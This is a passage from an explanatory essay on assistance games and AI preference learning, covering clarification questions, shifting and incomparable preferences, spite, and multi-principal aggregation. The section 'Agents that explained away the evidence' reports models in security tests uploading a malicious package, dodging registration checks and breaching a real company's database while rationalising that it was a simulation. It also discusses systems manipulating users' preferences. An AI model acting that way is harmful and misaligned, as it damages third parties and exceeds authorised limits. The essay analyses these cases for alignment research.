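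The reports then met the original needs less well, although their citations were just as accurate. Most often the systems did not indicate that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued instead of asking. Their search terms also came less from the user's question and more from what they had learned in training. In assistance-game terms, they acted on their prior when they could have asked for evidence.

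An assistant can be right to ask few questions. Someone who gets the wrong Annie can correct the mistake in a few seconds, so a question may be more trouble than it saves. A long report about the wrong period wastes much more of the reader's time, so the second study is stronger evidence of a problem.

Some systems do ask people for clarification. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that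 the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

Other researchers have trained models specifically to ask questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward good decisions about when and what to ask. Its models completed more tasks in shorter conversations, even though the training rewarded only the quality of the questions. The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) comes close to asking according to the value of information. It asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's hidden goal and help it use its tools.

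An assistant can also leave decisions to people without inferring what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained on existing text, without ratings, to increase the user's power to bring about changes they might want. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them. Increasing the user's power resembles keeping options open for a person whose θ is unknown, but an assistant that never estimates θ can't finish the task when the person would rather not decide.

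### Agents that explained away the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, decided to upload a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software is installed from. It needed an email address to register an account, and it first tried to pay for a phone number so it could get one. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that the repository had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a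 simulation.

Anthropic reran parts of this episode with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the task history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

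An assistance-game machine with reasonable values in its prior would have behaved differently. If solving the exercise is worth 10 and attacking a real company is worth −1,000, a 5% chance that the company is real gives the attack an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. The machine should therefore stop or ask long before it is certain that the company is real.

The incidents don't test this design, because Anthropic did not build these models as solutions to assistance games. The models also differed in how sensitive they were to evidence about what people wanted. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

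The incidents do bear on the design's assumption that the machine draws honest conclusions from its evidence. The calculation above protects nobody if the machine lowers its probability from 5% to zero without good evidence. AssistanceZero is partly protected because its training corrects its guesses about θ against the true plan, whether or not they suit the assistant. A language model trained only on its final score lacks that correction, but Anthropic found no single cause for the bias, and biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Additional alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

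## Changing, incomplete and conflicting preferences

The people who tested AssistanceZero had a complete plan of a house in front of them. An assistance game assumes that everyone has a similar plan for everything they care about, in the form of a single, unchanging θ that scores every outcome. But people change their minds, face options they can't rank, and sometimes wish each other harm.

### What counts as a preference

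Some objections to serving preferences rest on a narrow reading of the word. Russell uses it as economists do, for whatever a person would rather choose. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, an online summary of part of his book, distinguishes preferences in this sense from happiness. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks readers to imagine two films, each showing in detail a future life they might lead, and to say which life they would prefer. Someone comparing whole futures can care about justice, their children or a forest they will never visit, so serving preferences in this sense doesn't mean serving selfishness or momentary pleasure.

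Russell gives a similar answer to people who fear that his approach would eliminate human autonomy. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he says that in the long run people do not want to become enfeebled or too dependent on machines. A machine that serves their preferences has to take this into account.

Ranking whole futures also helps represent promises. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward added up moment by moment can't easily express the wish to keep a promise. For example, handing over £20 today may be good only because you promised to last week. A score for the whole history can include the promise, but it makes inference harder because even more explanations then fit the same behaviour.

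One objection remains under the wider definition. Suppose a patient refuses an operation out of fear, although she would rather have the future in which she recovers. A machine could spend a week calming her until she agreed. Under Russell's first principle, whether it should do so depends on how she ranks futures in which a machine has worked to calm her fears. Anyone who thinks her refusal settles the matter will object that her right to refuse should not depend on how much she values that right.

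### Machines that change what people want

The patient also shows that a machine can alter the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she orders fast food and tells it to forget what she said. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

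Carroll and colleagues model this by letting θ change over time, partly in response to what the machine does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob values a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values a day without them at −100 and a day with them at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Over ten days, the totals are:

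| Whose judgement counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that serves Bob's starting preferences leaves him alone, but one that adds up his daily satisfaction turns him into a conspiracy theory enthusiast if it plans at least three days ahead, because his new enthusiasm soon makes up for the first bad day. The standard assistance game can't describe this conflict because it treats his preferences, θ, as fixed. The machine would therefore take Bob's later enthusiasm as evidence that he had liked conspiracy theories all along.

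Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which preferences to serve:

| Preferences the machine serves | Cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It may pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine doesn't aim to help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
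| Those at each moment, but without altering how they develop | The machine may have to do almost nothing |
| Those at this moment, without planning ahead | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| All those the person could come to have, acting only if none of them favours inaction | There may be nothing the machine is allowed to do |

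Serving a person's starting preferences can do harm, although it looks like the safest option because the machine doesn't count any change in them as a gain. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A machine that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Similarly, if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the machine first learned his preferences, it would pull him back to conspiracy theories whenever he lost interest in them.

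The choice of rule already matters for chatbots. Carroll and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback to serving the final preferences, because raters judge a reply after it has had a chance to influence them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if success means satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

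Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every θ a person could have and what would cause each change, so observing Bob further would not help it find the right rule for deciding which version of him to serve.

We can't settle the matter from the numbers either. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and a personal-trainer app can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once energised, she values being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. Many people would like the app to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob. The two cases have the same mathematics, so a rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat them alike.

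In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests consulting people's preferences about the processes that change their preferences. Someone might welcome changes that come from reading or travel and reject those that come from manipulation. This would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if she approves of being coached and he disapproves of being fed propaganda. Carroll and colleagues agree that such preferences would be useful to include, though their model can't represent them directly. But these preferences can change too, and once the propaganda has converted Bob, he may be grateful for it.

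Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who change their minds, even without a theory of which self to serve. The researchers hope machines can learn to make similarly acceptable compromises.

### Options that a person can't rank

Even at a single moment, a person may not have a complete ranking of options for a machine to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good.

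If staying and leaving were equally good to her, an extra £100 for staying would decide the matter. For most people facing such a choice, it wouldn't. She prefers staying with the £100 to staying without it, but still can't rank either against leaving. No utility function fits this pattern, because if leaving had the same utility as both ways of staying, those two would have the same utility as each other, and she would not care about the £100.

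A machine that assumes she has a utility function will try to infer one even if she has none. It may attribute her hesitation to random error or to its own lack of data, and conclude that she slightly prefers leaving. It might then steer her towards leaving, although she has never formed that preference. Asking her doesn't solve this by itself. If she finally decides to leave, an ordinary assistance-game machine will take her decision as evidence that she preferred leaving all along, when she has only just made up her mind.

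Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that the person has none. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there is no correct exchange rate between them for a machine to discover, however much evidence it collects.

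Economists traditionally reply that a rational person must be able to rank everything, or others could exploit her. Suppose she holds a ticket for staying with £100. She has no preference between that and leaving, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between leaving and staying without the money, so she swaps again, and has lost £100 for nothing. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen showing that she can avoid this without ranking everything, by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up staying with £100, so she would refuse to stay without it.

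Another option is to repair the model. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, a person can have several utility functions that she cannot combine, and the robot can leave the decision to her. Spizzirri accepts that keeping several objectives separate is an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because when the machine acts it must still weigh the objectives, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking about every decision would take too long.

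That problem is much less serious for a machine that buys train tickets than for one that runs a country. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as shopping or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade comfort against time or quality against price. An assistant could use a score for these tasks and leave the rare hard choices to its user, after giving her the information she needs. To recognise the hard choices, it would need to consider the hypothesis that she has no preference between the options.

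Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that machines learn the reasons behind preferences. In their model, a person first judges the options by separate values, such as freedom and security, then combines these judgements as far as she can, and finally decides. A machine that had learned why she chose one job over another could better predict what she would think of a third. They suggest that language models could supply a rough understanding of the values involved.

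### Mistakes, spite and envy

People also choose badly by their own standards. In *Human Compatible*, Russell discusses the Go champion Lee Sedol, who made losing moves against the program AlphaGo. Lee wanted to win but misjudged which moves would lead to a win, so it would be absurd to infer from them that he wanted to lose. Defining preferences over futures allows for this kind of mistake in principle, but a machine still needs assumptions about human error to tell a mistake from a preference.

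Mistakes are harder to define when circumstances have shaped the preference itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people adapt their wishes to what is available. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely no longer want to. A machine that serves her present preferences will not change her situation. It could instead serve the preferences she would have had in other circumstances, but someone would have to decide which circumstances to use as the standard.

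Other preferences are well informed and nasty. Russell's treatment of these in *Human Compatible* separates a person's own well-being from how much they care about someone else's. Let w_A and w_B be the well-being of Alice and Bob, and let c_A be how much Alice cares about Bob and c_B how much he cares about her. Their utilities are

U_A = w_A + c_A × w_B

U_B = w_B + c_B × w_A

and a machine that adds them up maximises

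(1 + c_B) × w_A + (1 + c_A) × w_B

If Alice and Bob are indifferent to each other, their well-being counts equally. If Alice hates Bob so much that c_A is −2, his well-being has a weight of −1, and the machine will hurt him even when Alice gains nothing but satisfaction from it. Russell follows the economist John Harsanyi, who held that goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help that person hurt another. The machine should therefore treat a negative c_A as zero, which restores the weight of Bob's well-being to 1.

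This is an exception to the first principle, since the designers are deciding that some human preferences don't count. The exception is easy to accept for sadism, but envy has the same mathematical form. If Alice cares about being better off than Bob, her utility might be w_A + 0.5 × (w_A − w_B). This equals 1.5 × w_A − 0.5 × w_B, so Bob's well-being again has a negative weight. Ignoring every preference of this kind would remove much of the value people get from prizes, expensive watches and good addresses. Russell does not resolve this problem in the book, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists it among the open problems.

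Preferences about other people's well-being can also give more weight to people with many friends. If ten friends each care about Bob with a coefficient of 0.5, his well-being has a weight of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while the well-being of someone with no friends has a weight of 1. A machine could avoid this by counting only what people want for themselves, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences. But it would then ignore the concern for others that Russell's wide definition was meant to include.

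### Many people, one machine

The machine described so far has one user and no reason of its own to consider anybody else. *Human Compatible* describes a robot that delays the plane of the secretary-general of the United Nations because his meeting with its owner, Harriet, clashes with her anniversary dinner. Few people would want their neighbours to own such a robot. Russell also describes a robot that cares about everyone equally and tells Harriet to make her own dinner because people in South Sudan need its help more, but few people would buy it.

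In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extend the formal model to N people. The people have private reward functions R₁, …, R_N, and the robot maximises some combination W(R₁, …, R_N), such as the sum or the lowest of the rewards. In the version they study most closely, the people first demonstrate what they want, and the robot then acts for all of them.

This changes the game fundamentally. A single user shares the robot's objective, so she has no reason to mislead it. In a group, each person wants the robot to favour her own reward, while the robot is trying to serve them all. Suppose Alice wants the office at 20 degrees and Bob wants it at 24, and a heating system averages the temperatures they set during a trial. If both are honest, they get 22. But if Bob sets it to 28, the average is 24, exactly what he wants. In general, the best demonstration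 for him is as close as possible to

N × (his ideal) − (the sum of everyone else's demonstrations)

which here is 2 × 24 − 20 = 28. Fickinger and colleagues show that a similar calculation works against a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and that a computer can do it quickly. If Alice responds in the same way, she will set the temperature to 12.

A better way of combining demonstrations can't remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about methods that give each person a best strategy regardless of what the others do. If demonstrations have little effect on the people giving them, such a method must limit the robot to two possible outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between methods like these.

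The solution is to make lying unpleasant. If Bob has to work at 28 degrees for the whole trial, he may prefer to tell the truth. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper with the same main title, analyze this for three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random. Suppose Carol values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the others has voted for her second choice and the other for her third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3 = 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so she does better by lying.

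Now suppose that Carol votes by actually using the option, and that this matters as much to her as the robot's later choice. Honesty is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to her, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of possible voter values for which lying can help falls from one third to one ninth. If the demonstrations matter enough compared with what the robot does afterwards, honesty is always best. But a robot is most useful in the opposite case, when a short demonstration leads to years of work. Fickinger and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users' messages in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day, and they lost nothing by doing so.

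Even honest demonstrations may not reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose two colleagues value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. If they never make mistakes, the robot sees two people choose A and one choose B, however long it watches. It can't tell from these choices that B has the higher total value, at 1.98 compared with 1.02 for A.

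### Why addition is an ethical choice

Even if a machine knew everyone's preferences, somebody would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose one plan gives Alice 10 and Bob 1, and another gives them 5 each. The first plan has the higher total, 11 against 10, but the second is better for whoever is worse off. A machine cannot learn which of these matters more by observing Alice and Bob.

The sum also depends on how Alice's and Bob's utilities are scaled relative to each other, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. Doubling all of Bob's utilities leaves his own best choices unchanged, but it changes the plans' totals to 12 and 15, so the second plan now has the higher total. A machine that adds utilities must therefore assume how much one unit of Bob's utility counts compared with one unit of Alice's.

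The usual argument for adding people's utilities together is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that everyone has a utility function and holds the same beliefs, and that the machine maximises expected utility and agrees with any preference they all share. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who was equally likely to turn out to be any of the people affected would choose equal weights. His theorem also requires each person to have a complete ranking, which the would-be emigrant lacks.

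In his exchange with Noema, Russell defends adding up people's preferences by arguing that it already respects differences between cultures. If an action affects only people with communitarian values, or only individualists, the machine follows that group's values. When an action affects both groups and they disagree, someone has to make a trade-off, whether that is a machine, the United Nations or God. This is a good answer to the charge that such a machine would impose one culture's values on everybody, but it doesn't show that the trade-off should be a sum, or that people would accept a machine making it.

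Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that they would. Companies and governments have little incentive to build a machine that serves all of humanity equally, and a machine powerful enough to do so would give whoever controlled it enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each following standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on. A general assistant, for example, would learn what its user wants but refuse to help her hurt someone.

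Such standards need not maximise total enjoyment. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment might favour allowing it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the stories' authors could have a veto. People would still have to agree on who gets a veto and over what. The assistant would still have to infer what each user wants, but that would be only part of its job.
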